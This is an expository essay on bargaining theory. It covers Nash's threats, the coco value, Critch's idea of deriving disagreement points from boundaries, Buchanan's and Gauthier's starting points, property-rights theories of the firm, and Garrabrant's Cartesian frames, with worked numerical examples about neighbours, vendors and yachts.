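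If the first neighbour raids, the second ends up with nothing whether or not they raid back, so their threat to raid back is useful only because it would leave the first neighbour 2 units worse off. Suppose raiding back also left the second neighbour half a unit worse off, so that d was (2, −0.5). They should still threaten it, because the threat would raise their share of the agreed split from 3 to 3.75. But if talks failed, they would rather stay at home. Nash's solution therefore depends on the parties being able to bind themselves to their threats. Harsanyi and Selten included this ability in their definition of variable threats, which Kalai and Kalai quote, and contrasted variable threats with fixed threats, where the situation itself determines what happens without a deal.

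Nash explains where d comes from, but only by adding a list of what each party could do if talks fail. If only the first neighbour could raid, the split would be 7–3. If only the second could, it would be 4–6, and if neither could, 5–5. The neighbours value food the same way in all four cases, so the splits differ only because of the modeller's list of options, which decision theorists also leave unexplained.

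Nash left the nature of those options out of the problem, calling strategies "abstract objects without special qualities" and keeping only the parties' attitudes to the results. Raiding a garden is thus a row or column in a table like any other, and the theory doesn't record that it interferes with something belonging to somebody else.

### The coco value

Howard Raiffa, working independently of Nash, and later Ehud Kalai and Robert Rosenthal built similar models that combined threats with other bargaining solutions. The answers can differ, but Kalai and Kalai point out that they all coincide when the parties have *transferable utility*, meaning they can pass money or some similar resource between them and each party's utility is linear in it. The frontier of S is then a straight line along which one party gains exactly what the other gives up, and each solution divides the surplus over the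 disagreement point equally.

Kalai and Kalai calculate the common answer directly from the game, without a separate bargaining step. Let A and B be the tables of payoffs for the two players. The game splits into two parts:

(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2).

In the first, cooperative part, both players receive the average of their payoffs, so they want the same outcome. The value of this part is the highest average in the table. In the second, competitive part, one player receives half the difference between the payoffs, and the other loses the same amount. Its value is what each player can guarantee by playing as well as possible. The sum of these two values is the cooperative-competitive value, or *coco value*.

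To apply this to the neighbours, we add a third action, harvesting, which produces 5 units each if both choose it and otherwise has the same result as staying at home. The highest total is 10, so the cooperative part is worth 5 to each. In the competitive part, both neighbours do best to raid, which is worth (2 − 0)/2 = 1 to the first and −1 to the second. The coco value is (5, 5) + (1, −1) = (6, 4), the same as under Nash's variable threats. The neighbours harvest together, and the second gives one unit to the first.

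Side payments can also increase the total. In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) imagine two hot-dog vendors who choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and if they go to the same place they share its customers equally. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and make $300 and $100. The largest possible total is $680, with the first vendor at the beach and the second at the airport. Half of this, $340, is each vendor's cooperative part. The first vendor's advantage in the competitive part is $100, so the coco value is $440 for the first vendor and $240 for the second. To reach these amounts, the first vendor earns $600 at the beach and pays the second $160. If they couldn't make payments, the vendors would toss a coin for the beach under Nash's solution and expect $420 and $140,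 which is $120 less in total.

The coco value also has its own axioms, which Kalai and Kalai apply to the whole game. Nash's axioms apply only to the second step of his model, after the threats have fixed d. Kalai and Kalai use five axioms for games in which both players know all the payoffs. First, the players reach the highest total payoff. Second, adding a constant to a player's payoffs adds the same constant to that player's value. Third, a player who gets more than the other in every cell must not end up with less. Fourth, adding a strategy that only mixes existing ones does not change the value. Fifth, gaining a strategy never lowers a player's value. The first neighbour's value, for example, is 6 with the ability to raid and 4 without it.

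This last axiom constrains how an agreement may change when a player's options change, which is close to what an axiom about boundaries would have to do. But it applies to any new strategy, whether the player has learned to grow more food or to steal from the neighbour's garden. An arbitrator who wants people to reveal all their options has a reason to adopt it. Anyone who thinks a new way to steal shouldn't earn a larger share has a reason to reject it, but would need a way to tell the two kinds of strategy apart.

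The method requires enforceable agreements and works for two players. Kohlberg and Neyman's *Cooperative strategic games* gives a value for any number of players, which matches Kalai and Kalai's when there are two.

### How much does transferable utility assume?

Critch noted that the coco value doesn't assume a constant disagreement point, but he saw a problem with transferable utility because utility is hard to compare between people. The researcher John Wentworth replied in a comment that no such comparison is necessary. He argued that transferable utility requires only money, or something like it, in amounts small enough that each party's utility is roughly linear in it.

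An example from Nash's 1950 paper helps show why Wentworth is right about comparisons. Bill and Jack can swap some belongings but have no money. Under Nash's solution, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. This doesn't mean that Bill gets the better deal, because multiplying Jack's utilities by ten would lead to the same swap. If the numbers are instead sums of money and the two can also pay each other, the largest total gain is 18, and Nash's solution gives each of them 9. Scale invariance still holds, so they gain equal amounts of money, but this doesn't imply that they are equally pleased.

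Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, objected that in the games that matter most, the stakes are too large for utility to be roughly linear in money. His example was superintelligent AI systems deciding what to do with the resources of the reachable universe. The same difficulty can arise on a much smaller scale. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff t between 0 and 1. The EU's utility is 1 − t, the candidate's is t, and both get 0 if talks fail. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both set the tariff at one half. If the candidate becomes more averse to risk, so that its utility follows the curve √t, it gets less under both solutions, and they no longer agree. Nash's sets the tariff at one third and Kalai and Smorodinsky's at about 0.38.

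Wentworth conceded that Kokotajlo's point seemed true. He guessed that the coco value could be extended to cases where utility is a smooth function of money, with utility needing to be linear only for small changes, but said he hadn't looked into it. His guess is plausible, but the extension would not be simple. The rate at which one party's utility converts into the other's would depend on the agreement they reach, so a theorist would have to look for an agreement consistent with the conversion rate it implies. There might be several, and the theorist would again have to choose between them.

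## Can boundaries settle what each party gets if talks fail?

Nash's model of threats starts from a list of what each party could do to the other, and Critch looked for something to limit this list. His argument starts from the assumption, in both Nash's 1950 solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, that the disagreement point d is constant, so nothing the parties do during the talks can change it.

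Critch pointed out that what a negotiator gets without a deal often depends on how they behaved during the talks. If someone makes an unacceptable threat in a business negotiation, the other side may go to the police and have them arrested. If the talks had failed in a more normal way, the other side would just have gone home.

So d is constant only if something protects it from what happens in the talks. Critch thought each party needs a safe place to walk away to, which for many people is their home. Where there are norms against attacking people and meddling in their private lives, both parties can always "go home and do your own thing", which makes bargaining simpler. A home has a boundary around it, so Critch proposed finding d by looking for boundaries that are already somewhat protected before the talks begin.

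Critch gave three questions to ask in order. Is there a strong physical boundary around each party? If not, does a social convention protect the boundary? If there is no convention, would the parties have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which of them they would turn out to be? If so, Critch suggested, they might already have such a convention in effect, even though they never discussed it.

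The proposal has two steps:

boundary B → disagreement point d(B) → agreement F(S, d(B))

Here F is a bargaining solution such as Nash's, applied to the feasible set S. Critch gave no formula for deriving d from B, but he described parties who disengage and use the resources inside their boundaries. We can therefore let dᵢ(B) be the highest utility that party i can reach without crossing B. This is a single number only if nothing the other party does on their own side affects party i.

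When the two neighbours could raid each other's gardens, d was (2, 0) and they split the harvest 6–4. If a fence makes raids impossible, they can only stay at home without a deal, so d returns to (2, 2) and the split returns to 5–5.

### How strong does the fence have to be?

Most fences make raids harder but not impossible. Suppose climbing this one takes effort worth 3 units of food. The first neighbour could take only 2 units from the other garden, so a raid would leave them 1 unit worse off than staying at home, and the fence is enough to deter them.

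But the fence isn't strong enough to stop a threat. If the first neighbour can commit to raiding when talks fail, d becomes (1, 0) and the split 5.5–4.5. The threat works because the second neighbour would lose 2 units from the raid and the first only 1. The threat stops being useful when climbing the fence takes effort worth at least 4 units, twice what it takes to deter an actual raid. Physical strength therefore protects d only if the boundary is much stronger than it needs to be to deter actual raids, or if the parties can't commit to their threats.

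A convention can remove any gain from threats that a boundary leaves. If the village fines every raider 4 units, the first neighbour gains nothing by threatening a raid, even without a fence. A fine of 2 units is enough if the village gives it to the victim, because each unit then both lowers the raider's payoff and raises the victim's. The police in Critch's example go further and punish the threat itself.

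Behind the veil of ignorance, the case for respecting boundaries depends on how often threats are carried out, or on a dislike of risk. Suppose each neighbour has an equal chance of turning out to be the better raider. With a rule against raids, each gets 5. Without one, each gets 6 or 4, which also averages 5. These neighbours value every unit of food equally, so they don't mind the risk and have no reason to prefer the rule if talks always succeed. But if talks fail one time in ten, the rule is worth having, because each expects 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7 with it and 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 without it.

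A fence also doesn't prevent harm that can be done without crossing it. In *The Limits of Liberty*, the economist James Buchanan (1975) imagines a neighbour who keeps playing his stereo in the small hours, and being tempted to annoy him in return with a power mower. Suppose that only the second of our neighbours has a stereo, and that a night of loud music leaves both too tired to garden properly, so that the first loses a whole unit of food and the second loses half a unit. The second neighbour can threaten to play the stereo every night until there is a deal. This changes d from (2, 2) to (1, 1.5) and raises the second neighbour's share from 5 to 5.25.

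We could decide that noise crosses the boundary too. The boundary would then separate what each neighbour may do from what they may not, rather than follow the fence. Buchanan thought of property in this way. A landowner can usually stop others from hunting or camping on the land, but may have to let a utility company in, and zoning rules may limit how the owner uses it.

### The neighbours move the fence

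Now suppose the neighbours move the fence so that the only well is on the first neighbour's side. The first garden then produces 3 units and the second produces 1. Nobody can raid, so d = (3, 1), and under Nash's solution the first neighbour gets (10 + 3 − 1)/2 = 6 units and the second gets 4. This is the same split as when they could raid each other and the first neighbour was the better raider.

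If the two gardens always produce 4 units between them, d can be anything from (4, 0) to (0, 4), depending on where the fence is, so the agreed split can be anything from 7–3 to 3–7. If the theory doesn't determine where the fence goes, the indeterminacy has moved from the disagreement point to the boundary.

Boundaries still help when everyone knows where they are. The parties can inspect a fence, for example, even though they may never find out what would have happened without a deal. Critch asked which protections exist before the negotiation, so he didn't need to derive the boundary's position from anything else.

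The proposal helps less when the parties are arguing about the boundary itself. Critch observed that wars are almost entirely about violations of existing boundaries, or threats of them, and about what the new boundaries will be. In such negotiations, the parties may not agree on any B from which to calculate d. If the neighbours bargain over where the fence goes, they also need a disagreement point for that bargain, and it has to come from some other boundary.

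### Nesov's hierarchy of bargains

In a comment on Critch's post, Vladimir Nesov proposed a hierarchy of bargains, each of which has to respect the agents' boundaries. If the agents can't reach a bargain without violating those boundaries, they escalate from trade towards conflict. They can then try to bargain again, with tighter and less comfortable boundaries, and if that fails too, they escalate further.

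For the neighbours, the outermost boundary might be the fence, the next the walls of their houses, and the last their own skin. Suppose they fail to agree on the harvest, and the fence is too weak to stop raids. Before anyone raids, they can still bargain over the 4 units in the gardens. If this bargain fails too, both raid and end up with (2, 0). Agreeing would save 2 units, which they divide equally, giving (3, 1). This becomes the disagreement point for the harvest, and the split is again 6–4.

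The extra bargain has made no difference, because dividing a surplus equally leaves the gap between the two parties' payoffs unchanged. The first neighbour is 2 units ahead after the raids and stays 2 units ahead in the bargains over the gardens and the harvest. However many levels we add, the split depends only on the lowest one, at least when the parties are dividing something like food that both value linearly. With other utilities, the levels in between could matter.

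Nesov's hierarchy is therefore a plausible account of how conflicts escalate, but it leaves open what happens at the lowest level. He thought escalation might continue until the agents can no longer assess how good an outcome is, and was unsure what would happen after that. He didn't count the destruction of one agent as the lowest level, because that cuts the game short. If he is right, the lowest level may have no utilities from which to calculate the levels above.

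### Buchanan starts from a fight

Buchanan traced property to a need for boundaries between "mine and thine". In his example, Robin Hood and Little John meet in the middle of a footbridge wide enough for only one of them. No natural rule determines who should back off. If both know that Little John owns the bridge, Robin Hood can ask for permission or pay to cross.

Buchanan also held that boundaries determine who the bargainers are. He wrote that drawing up property rights is "the instrument or means through which a 'person' is initially defined". He described a range from a slave with no rights to someone who may do anything physically possible, including to other people. Buchanan thus connected bargaining with the boundaries of the bargainers before Critch did, although Buchanan's boundaries are sets of rights and don't have to follow any physical layer.

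Buchanan thought economists had explained how property rights change but not where they come from. Harold Demsetz, for example, had described how Indigenous peoples of the Labrador peninsula once shared their hunting grounds. When French traders drove up the price of beaver skins, the animals became scarce, and the hunters divided the land into private territories. Buchanan objected that the hunters must already have recognised each other's rights in order to negotiate this change. The neighbours, too, must recognise each other's rights before they can bargain over their fence.

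His own explanation begins with two people living without law and one scarce good, which falls on each of them in fixed amounts, like rain. Both put effort into seizing the good and defending what they have, until a little more effort would bring no net gain. Buchanan called the result the *natural distribution*. Both can then see that much of this effort is wasted, so they agree to limit their behaviour and share what they save. In his version of the Labrador history, the tribes fight over the beaver until a natural distribution emerges, then settle on territories so that they can put less effort into war.

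Buchanan illustrated this with a table of payoffs. The natural distribution gives the two people 9 and 2, and respecting each other's rights gives them 19 and 7. Both gain but remain unequal, and he saw no reason to expect equality when people enter the agreement with different strengths. Even if one of them held the entire supply of the good before they agreed, both could still gain by giving up the fight. The exact rights they settle on depend partly on how well they bargain.

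Buchanan describes two contracts. People agree on rights in the first, which allows them to trade in the second, the one economists usually study. In Critch's terms, people choose B in the first contract, with the natural distribution as the disagreement point, and the second contract starts from d(B).

The result is a derived boundary, because it depends on how well each party can fight, and it can move. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a later chapter of the book, Buchanan argues that the rights people will accept depend on what they expect from a renegotiation, and that this varies between communities and over time. If the second neighbour became stronger, the old fence might no longer be acceptable to both. A convention that keeps d constant during one negotiation may therefore not keep it constant for a generation.

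Buchanan still has to start with two separate people. In another chapter, *Constitutional Contract*, he says that an individual in the initial setting has no goods or resources in the fundamental sense, because rights to them don't exist yet. But people already differ in their tastes and capacities, and they fight with their own bodies, so he has to take the boundary of the body as given.

### Gauthier rules out gains from harm

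In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) rejected both the natural distribution and John Harsanyi's threat point as starting points for bargaining. The threat point is the outcome if both sides carry out their threats. Gauthier's own starting point excludes any advantage that people gain by making others worse off. He called this condition the *proviso* and took it from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, who had required anyone acquiring property to leave "enough, and as good" for others.

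The three starting points lead to different agreements between the neighbours. So that the natural distribution and the threat point differ, suppose again that raiding back would leave the second neighbour half a unit worse off than staying at home. Without a deal or binding threats, the first neighbour would raid and the second would stay at home.

| Starting point | d | Split under Nash's rule |
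|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution (Buchanan) | (4, 0) | 7–3 |
| Threat point (Harsanyi) | (2, −0.5) | 6.25–3.75 |
| No gains from worsening others (Gauthier) | (2, 2) | 5–5 |

Gauthier's theory gives the same split as a strong fence, without requiring one. Hardin (2009), in *Bargaining for Justice*, explains that the surplus in this theory is whatever cooperation produces beyond what people could have made without interacting with others. For the neighbours, that baseline is what each can grow at home.

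The proviso also restricts where the fence may go, which Critch's three protections don't. Suppose both neighbours were using the well before the first one fenced it off. The first neighbour's garden improved from 2 units to 3 because the second's fell from 2 to 1, so the proviso rules this out and d should still be (2, 2). But if the first neighbour dug the well on land that nobody was using, and the second's garden never produced more than 1 unit, the proviso allows the same fence. The disagreement point therefore depends on the fence's history as well as its position.

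The proviso constrains which boundaries can set d, so it is more like an axiom about boundaries than anything in Nash's theory is. Its weakness is that it needs a baseline. To say that fencing the well made the second neighbour worse off, we have to say what they would otherwise have had, and two people who disagree about the fence may well disagree about that too. Someone who doesn't already accept the proviso might also ask why the stronger neighbour should bargain as if they were no stronger. Buchanan can answer that neighbour, because under his bargain each side does at least as well as in the fight, but that bargain lets the stronger neighbour keep most of what they could take.

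### Who owns the printing press?

Economists who study firms have gone furthest in treating a boundary as a variable. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) defines a firm as the assets it owns, so its boundary moves whenever it buys or sells a machine. The paper defines ownership as *residual control*, the right to make any decision about an asset that a contract hasn't already settled.

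In one of Grossman and Hart's examples, a publisher has a contract with a printer for a certain number of copies of a book, then learns that another print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't mention another run, so whoever owns the press decides whether to print it. A printer who owns the press can refuse to print if talks fail, and so get a larger share of the profit. Grossman and Hart assume that the two sides will reach an efficient agreement whoever owns the press. Ownership affects how the two sides divide the gains, which affects how much each invests in the relationship beforehand.

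In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) reduce ownership to the right to exclude others from using an asset, which makes it much like a fence. They imagine a chef who can spend 100 learning a cuisine for a luxury cruise. The cruise is then worth 240 to a tycoon, the only possible customer. The chef and the tycoon could easily replace the yacht's skipper, unless the skipper owns the yacht.

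If the skipper owns the yacht, all three have to agree to the cruise. They split the 240 equally and the chef gets 80, which doesn't cover the 100 that the training costs, so the chef never learns the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, only the tycoon and the chef have to agree, so the chef gets 120 and the training is worthwhile. The two cases differ only in where the boundary lies, not in anyone's tastes or skills.

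In their general model, Hart and Moore use the Shapley value to divide the gains. It gives each person the average of what they would add on joining the group, taken over every order in which the members could join. They report that their main ideas also hold for several other ways of dividing the gains.

Grossman and Hart also suppose that the parties choose the boundary, allocating ownership in the way that distorts their investments least. If transferring the yacht from the skipper to the tycoon makes the cruise possible, it creates enough extra value for the tycoon to buy the yacht and leave everyone better off. But efficiency can't determine where the neighbours put their fence, because they harvest 10 units wherever it is. It could only if the fence's position affected something they did beforehand, such as improving the soil.

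Efficiency doesn't determine the price of the yacht either. The price depends on what the tycoon and the skipper each have before the sale, so somebody must already own the yacht. Grossman and Hart also define ownership as covering every use of an asset that the owner hasn't given away and nobody has taken by force. Their theory begins after Buchanan's first contract, when the parties know who owns what and can rely on the courts to enforce their rights.

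### Waiting is different from walking away

Even when ownership is settled, which agreement follows from a disagreement point depends on what "no deal" means. An *inside option* is what a party gets while the talks continue, such as wages from a current job. An *outside option* is what a party can get only by ending the talks for good, such as a new job on another ship.

de Meza and Lockwood (1998), in *Does asset ownership always motivate managers?*, showed that this difference can overturn the conclusions of the property-rights theory. When managers can pursue other work while they negotiate, the original results hold. When taking another job ends the negotiation, it is sometimes better for someone with an important investment to make not to own the assets they work with.

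De Meza and Lockwood give a numerical example in a later paper, *Appropriability, Investment Incentives and the Property Rights Theory of the Firm* (2003). A skipper can spend 11 researching charts, which raises a cruise's revenue from 80 to 100. The skipper and the chef then bargain over the revenue. Working alone, a skipper who owns the yacht earns 60 after doing the research and 50 otherwise. A skipper who doesn't own it earns 20 with or without the research. A chef working alone earns 50 with the yacht and 20 without it.

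If these are inside options, Nash's solution applies. A skipper who owns the yacht and does the research gets 60 + (100 − 60 − 20)/2 = 70, compared with 50 + (80 − 50 − 20)/2 = 55 without the research. The gain of 15 exceeds the research's cost of 11. If the chef owns the yacht, the skipper gets 35 with the research and 25 without it, a gain of 10, which is less than the cost. So the skipper should own the yacht.

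Outside options work differently when the parties take turns making offers. They split the revenue equally unless one of them could get more than half by leaving, in which case that party gets exactly the value of leaving and the other gets the rest. A skipper who owns the yacht now gets 60 with the research and 50 without it, a gain of 10, so the research isn't worth doing. If the chef owns the yacht, the chef gets 50 either way and the skipper gets the rest, which is 50 with the research and 30 without it. The skipper's gain is now 20, so the chef should own the yacht.

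| Yacht's owner | Skipper's gain if options are inside | Skipper's gain if options are outside |
|---|---|---|
| Skipper | 15, so does the research | 10, so doesn't |
| Chef | 10, so doesn't | 20, so does the research |

The original conclusion can hold again if some of the investment stays with the yacht. Suppose the skipper also modifies the keel, which raises the total cost to 16 and makes the yacht worth 10 more to whoever owns it if the talks fail. With outside options, a skipper who owns the yacht now gains 20 by investing. If the chef owns it, the better keel improves the chef's outside option and the skipper gains only 10. In *Theory of firm scope*, Hart and Holmstrom (2002) acknowledge that in extensions of the theory it can be best to take assets away from someone to improve their incentives.

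This matters for Critch's proposal because his picture of people taking their ball and going home sounds like an outside option. Suppose the neighbours have moved the fence, so that the first can get 3 units at home and the second 1. If they eat from their gardens while they argue over the harvest, these are inside options and the split is 6–4. But if going home means giving up on the harvest for good, and neither gets anything from their garden until then, the split is 5–5, because neither would get more than half the harvest by leaving. In that case, moving the fence doesn't affect the agreement unless the first garden produces more than 5 units.

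A boundary therefore doesn't determine an agreement, even when it determines exactly what each party already has. We also need to know whether the parties can use what they have while they are still negotiating.

Nobody seems to have developed Critch's proposal into a formal theory that derives disagreement points from boundaries, although economists may have done something equivalent under another name. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms*, an informal follow-up, connects boundaries with game theory, but its subject is why agents would preserve them. A formal model in Tatur's *On Bargaining Norms as Solutions to Cost–Minimization Problems* comes closer. In this model, people may be able to impose an outcome that violates a social norm, but only at a cost. Tatur looks for the agreements that a society can most easily sustain as norms. Depending on his assumptions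 about the technology, these can be Nash's solution, Kalai and Smorodinsky's, or an equal split of the money. The effort of climbing a fence is a cost of this kind, so a theorist could use the strength of a boundary to help choose the bargaining solution F as well as the disagreement point.

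## Can a theory treat the division into agent and environment as something that varies?

Grossman and Hart could treat a firm's boundary as a variable because firms buy and sell machines. A theorist who wants to do the same for agents in general needs a notation for describing and comparing different ways of dividing the same world. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed one in a series of posts that starts with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020). He objected that traditional models begin with an agent and an environment in a simple, stable input-output relation, and don't allow switching between different divisions. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presents the core of the theory to philosophers.

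The name alludes to Descartes, who thought the mind was separate from the material world. Within any one frame, the agent is likewise separate from its environment, but the frame is only one way to divide the world into agent and environment.

### A decision table over possible worlds

Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple

C = (A, E, ·),

where A is the set of acts the agent can choose between, E is the set of states the environment can be in, and the dot is a function that turns each act a and state e into a world a · e. If A and E are small, we can write the frame as a table with a row for each act and a column for each state. This looks like Savage's table, but here W stays the same while A and E vary, so many frames can describe one set of worlds. The columns can also include other people's choices.

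Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver who can take a seaside road or the highway. The seaside road has a good view in the sun but is slow in the rain. The worlds in this example are numbers measuring how much she likes each outcome.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The driver then discovers a country road with a nice view, which is as fast as the highway in any weather. Her new frame has a third row, with a 6 in every column.

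To compare two frames over the same worlds, the theory uses a *morphism*. A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every a in A and f in F. The function g translates acts forwards and h translates states backwards. If we take an act from the first frame and a state from the second, we can either translate the state and look up the result in the first table, or translate the act and look up the result in the second. The equation requires both routes to lead to the same world.

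Roughly, a morphism from one frame to another shows that the second agent can do whatever the first can. There is a morphism from the driver's old frame to her new one, which translates each road and each kind of weather into itself. The seaside road in the sun, for example, leads to 7 in both tables. But there is no morphism in the other direction, because it would have to translate the country road into an old road that also leads to 6, and the old table contains no 6.

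### When two frames describe the same situation

If two rows or two columns of a table have the same entries, replacing one with the other makes no difference to which world results. Two frames are *biextensionally equivalent* if, after we delete duplicate rows and columns, they are the same apart from their labels. The theory mostly treats equivalent frames as the same frame.

Duplicates often appear when a modeller describes the worlds in less detail. In another of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, someone decides whether to ask for chocolate, and gets fruit if they don't ask or if there is no chocolate. There are four possible states, because the fruit may be apples or oranges and there may or may not be chocolate. If the modeller records only how much the person enjoys the snack, which is 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate, the columns for apples and oranges become identical, and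 the four states collapse into two.

People simplify a decision before making it, and Savage left open the problem that the best act in the simplified version may not be the best in a more detailed one. Frames make the relation between the two descriptions explicit. Garrabrant and colleagues hope this will help with Savage's problem, but they don't show that it does.

### Two kinds of subagent

Game theorists divide the world into separate players, so it is hard for them to represent an agent inside another agent, such as an assistant in the sales department of a company. In the theory of frames, the assistant can be a *subagent* of both the department and the company.

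An *additive* subagent faces the same environment but has fewer acts to choose from. If the driver promises never to take the country road, she returns to her old frame, so the driver who has made the promise is an additive subagent of the driver who hasn't.

A *multiplicative* subagent is like one member of a team. Suppose a function f(x, y, z) determines the world from one member's choice x, the other members' choices y and the state z of everything else. If X, Y and Z are the sets of these choices and states, then

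- the team's frame is (X × Y, Z), and
- the member's frame is (X, Y × Z).

Both frames use the same function f, and the only change is that Y has moved from the agent to the environment. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, a later post in the series, describes the difference as one between having fewer options and having less refined ones. A single player can't choose exactly what the team does, but can narrow it down.

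### Two people try to meet

Suppose Ann and Ben have lost each other in a park. Each can go left or right, and the weather is dry or wet, so there are eight possible worlds. Meeting is worth 10 to both if it is dry and 6 if it is wet, and missing each other is worth 0. If Ann and Ben are a single agent, their frame has four acts and two states. The entries show only the utility of each world.

| Team | Dry | Wet |
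|---|---|---|
| Both go left | 10 | 6 |
| Ann left, Ben right | 0 | 0 |
| Ann right, Ben left | 0 | 0 |
| Both go right | 10 | 6 |

If Ann is the agent, Ben's choice is part of her environment. She has two acts and there are four states.

| Ann | Ben left, dry | Ben left, wet | Ben right, dry | Ben right, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 |

The two tables contain the same eight worlds, but the team can guarantee at least 6 by going the same way, whereas Ann can guarantee only 0 because Ben might go the other way. Moving the boundary has changed what the agent can guarantee, even though nothing in the park is different.

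These figures apply when nobody randomises. If Ann tosses a coin, and Ben's choice doesn't depend on how it lands, her expected utility is at least 3. But the theory has no probabilities, so it can't express this.

When an agent's boundary expands to include someone else's choice, the agent can still guarantee everything it could before. If Ann could secure a result whatever Ben did, the two of them acting as one agent could secure it too, because Ann could do the same thing and Ben could do anything. An agent also keeps its guarantees when it gains acts and its environment stays the same. The theory of frames therefore constrains how an agent's powers change with its boundary, which Savage's theory can't do.

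This is consistent with Nash's bargainers gaining by committing themselves to threats, because they gain through the other party's response. A commitment in a frame deletes rows and leaves the columns unchanged. The columns list what the environment might do, with no prediction of what it will do.

The example is also relevant to the old question of whether rational individuals can form an irrational group. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that frames could help answer it, because a theorist can hold the group and its members to the same standard. Suppose the standard is to choose the act with the best guarantee. Both of Ann's acts guarantee 0, so she may choose either, and so may Ben. If Ann goes left and Ben goes right, each has met the standard, but the team has chosen an act that guarantees 0 when it could have had 6.

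In practice, the team has its four acts only if Ann and Ben can coordinate, for example by phone. The frame assumes that they can. Theorists of team reasoning ask when people may treat a joint act as something "we" can choose, and the theory of frames doesn't address that question.

### Four operations

The theory has four basic operations for turning one frame into another. *Committing* deletes some of the agent's acts. *Assuming* deletes some of the environment's states. If we assume dry weather, for example, the team can guarantee 10. *Externalizing* moves a choice from the agent to the environment, and *internalizing* does the reverse.

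Externalizing moves Ben from the agent to the environment and also introduces conditional plans. The modeller sorts the team's acts into groups, such as those where Ben goes left and those where he goes right. The environment then determines the group, and the agent needs a plan that picks one act from each group. Ann has four such plans: always go left, always go right, go the same way as Ben, or go the opposite way. Her frame is now four by four, and she can guarantee 6 on her own by going the same way as Ben.

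The modeller could instead sort the acts by Ann's direction and let her choose the group. Ben is then the one with four plans, which combine with the two kinds of weather to give Ann's environment eight states. In some of these states, Ben goes the opposite way whatever Ann does, so she can again guarantee only 0.

| Agent | Acts × states | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 4 × 2 | 6 |
| Ann, if neither can respond to the other | 2 × 4 | 0 |
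| Ann, if she can respond to Ben | 4 × 4 | 6 |
| Ann, if Ben can respond to her | 2 × 8 | 0 |

The last three frames are all multiplicative subagents of the team, and all put Ann on one side of the boundary and Ben on the other. What Ann can guarantee depends both on who is inside the boundary and on who can respond to whom.

Garrabrant's introduction uses a similar idea to define observation. An agent can observe whether something is true if, for any two of its acts, it also has an act that matches the first when the thing is true and the second when it is false. By this definition, Ann can observe Ben's direction only in the four-by-four frame. The definition doesn't mention any channel for receiving information, such as sight.

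Internalizing doesn't always restore the frame that was externalized, though Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as the inverse of externalizing. If we internalize Ben's direction in Ann's two-by-four frame, the agent has the team's four acts again. But each state of the environment now specifies the weather for each of Ben's directions, so there are four states instead of two. In one of them, it is dry if Ben goes left and wet if he goes right. The team can still guarantee 6, though its frame now allows for weather that depends on Ben's direction.

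### The decomposition theorem

Some subagents are neither purely additive nor purely multiplicative. Suppose Ann and Ben can also stay at home, so that as a team they have nine acts. Ann's two-by-four frame leaves out staying at home for both of them and also moves Ben into the environment. To cover such cases, the theory defines a subagent more generally as an agent that plays a game whose outcomes are the larger agent's acts. Here is Ann's game:

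| | Ben goes left | Ben goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes left** | team act: both left | team act: Ann left, Ben right |
| **Ann goes right** | team act: Ann right, Ben left | team act: both right |

This table is a Cartesian frame over the set of the team's acts instead of worlds. If we combine each of its columns with each state of the weather, we get back Ann's two-by-four frame.

The decomposition theorem breaks every subagent relation into one additive step and one multiplicative step. More exactly, C₀ is a subagent of C₁ if and only if some frame C₂ is an additive subagent of C₁ and C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of C₂.

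The proof constructs C₂ from the subagent's game. Only four of the team's nine acts appear in Ann's game, so we delete the other five. Deleting them commits the team to going out, which makes C₂ an additive subagent of the original team. Each of the four remaining acts results from some combination of Ann's choice and Ben's, which makes Ann a multiplicative subagent of C₂. The weather hasn't changed, so combining Ann's game with C₂ gives the same frame as combining it with C₁. The same construction works for any subagent. The converse follows because both kinds of step produce subagents, and a subagent of a subagent is a subagent.

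Either step can be trivial. The driver who promises to avoid the country road needs only the additive one.

### What frames leave out

A modeller can use frames to state that two boundaries divide the same world and to work out what follows for the agents on either side. But each frame still has a fixed boundary, and the modeller supplies the list of acts, as in Savage's and Jeffrey's theories. If the modeller lists "press the button" for the person with the injured arm, the theory treats it as an act the person can freely choose.

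The theory also can't represent a part of the agent that the agent doesn't control. If we make the stick on the staircase part of the person by internalizing its condition, the person can choose whether the stick is sound, and so can guarantee a quick descent. Internalizing makes sense for Ben, because he and Ann can decide together which way he goes, but nobody decides whether a stick has a crack in it. In a frame, everything the agent doesn't choose has to go in the environment, including the condition of its own limbs.

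Garrabrant and colleagues list adding a probability measure over environments as future work. Without one, the theory can't express the rule to maximise expected utility. The researchers expect utility to be easier to add, and the numbers in the driver's table give some indication of how to do it.

Adding probabilities may be difficult, because different boundaries require different probabilities. If the team thinks that rain has a probability of 0.5, meeting has an expected utility of 8. Ann also needs a probability that Ben will go left. The team's frame can't supply it, since the team decides which way Ben goes. And if Spohn and Levi are right that people can't assign probabilities to the acts they are deciding between, Ann's probability for Ben's choice has to disappear when the two become one agent. An axiom that connects probabilities across boundaries would have to allow for this.

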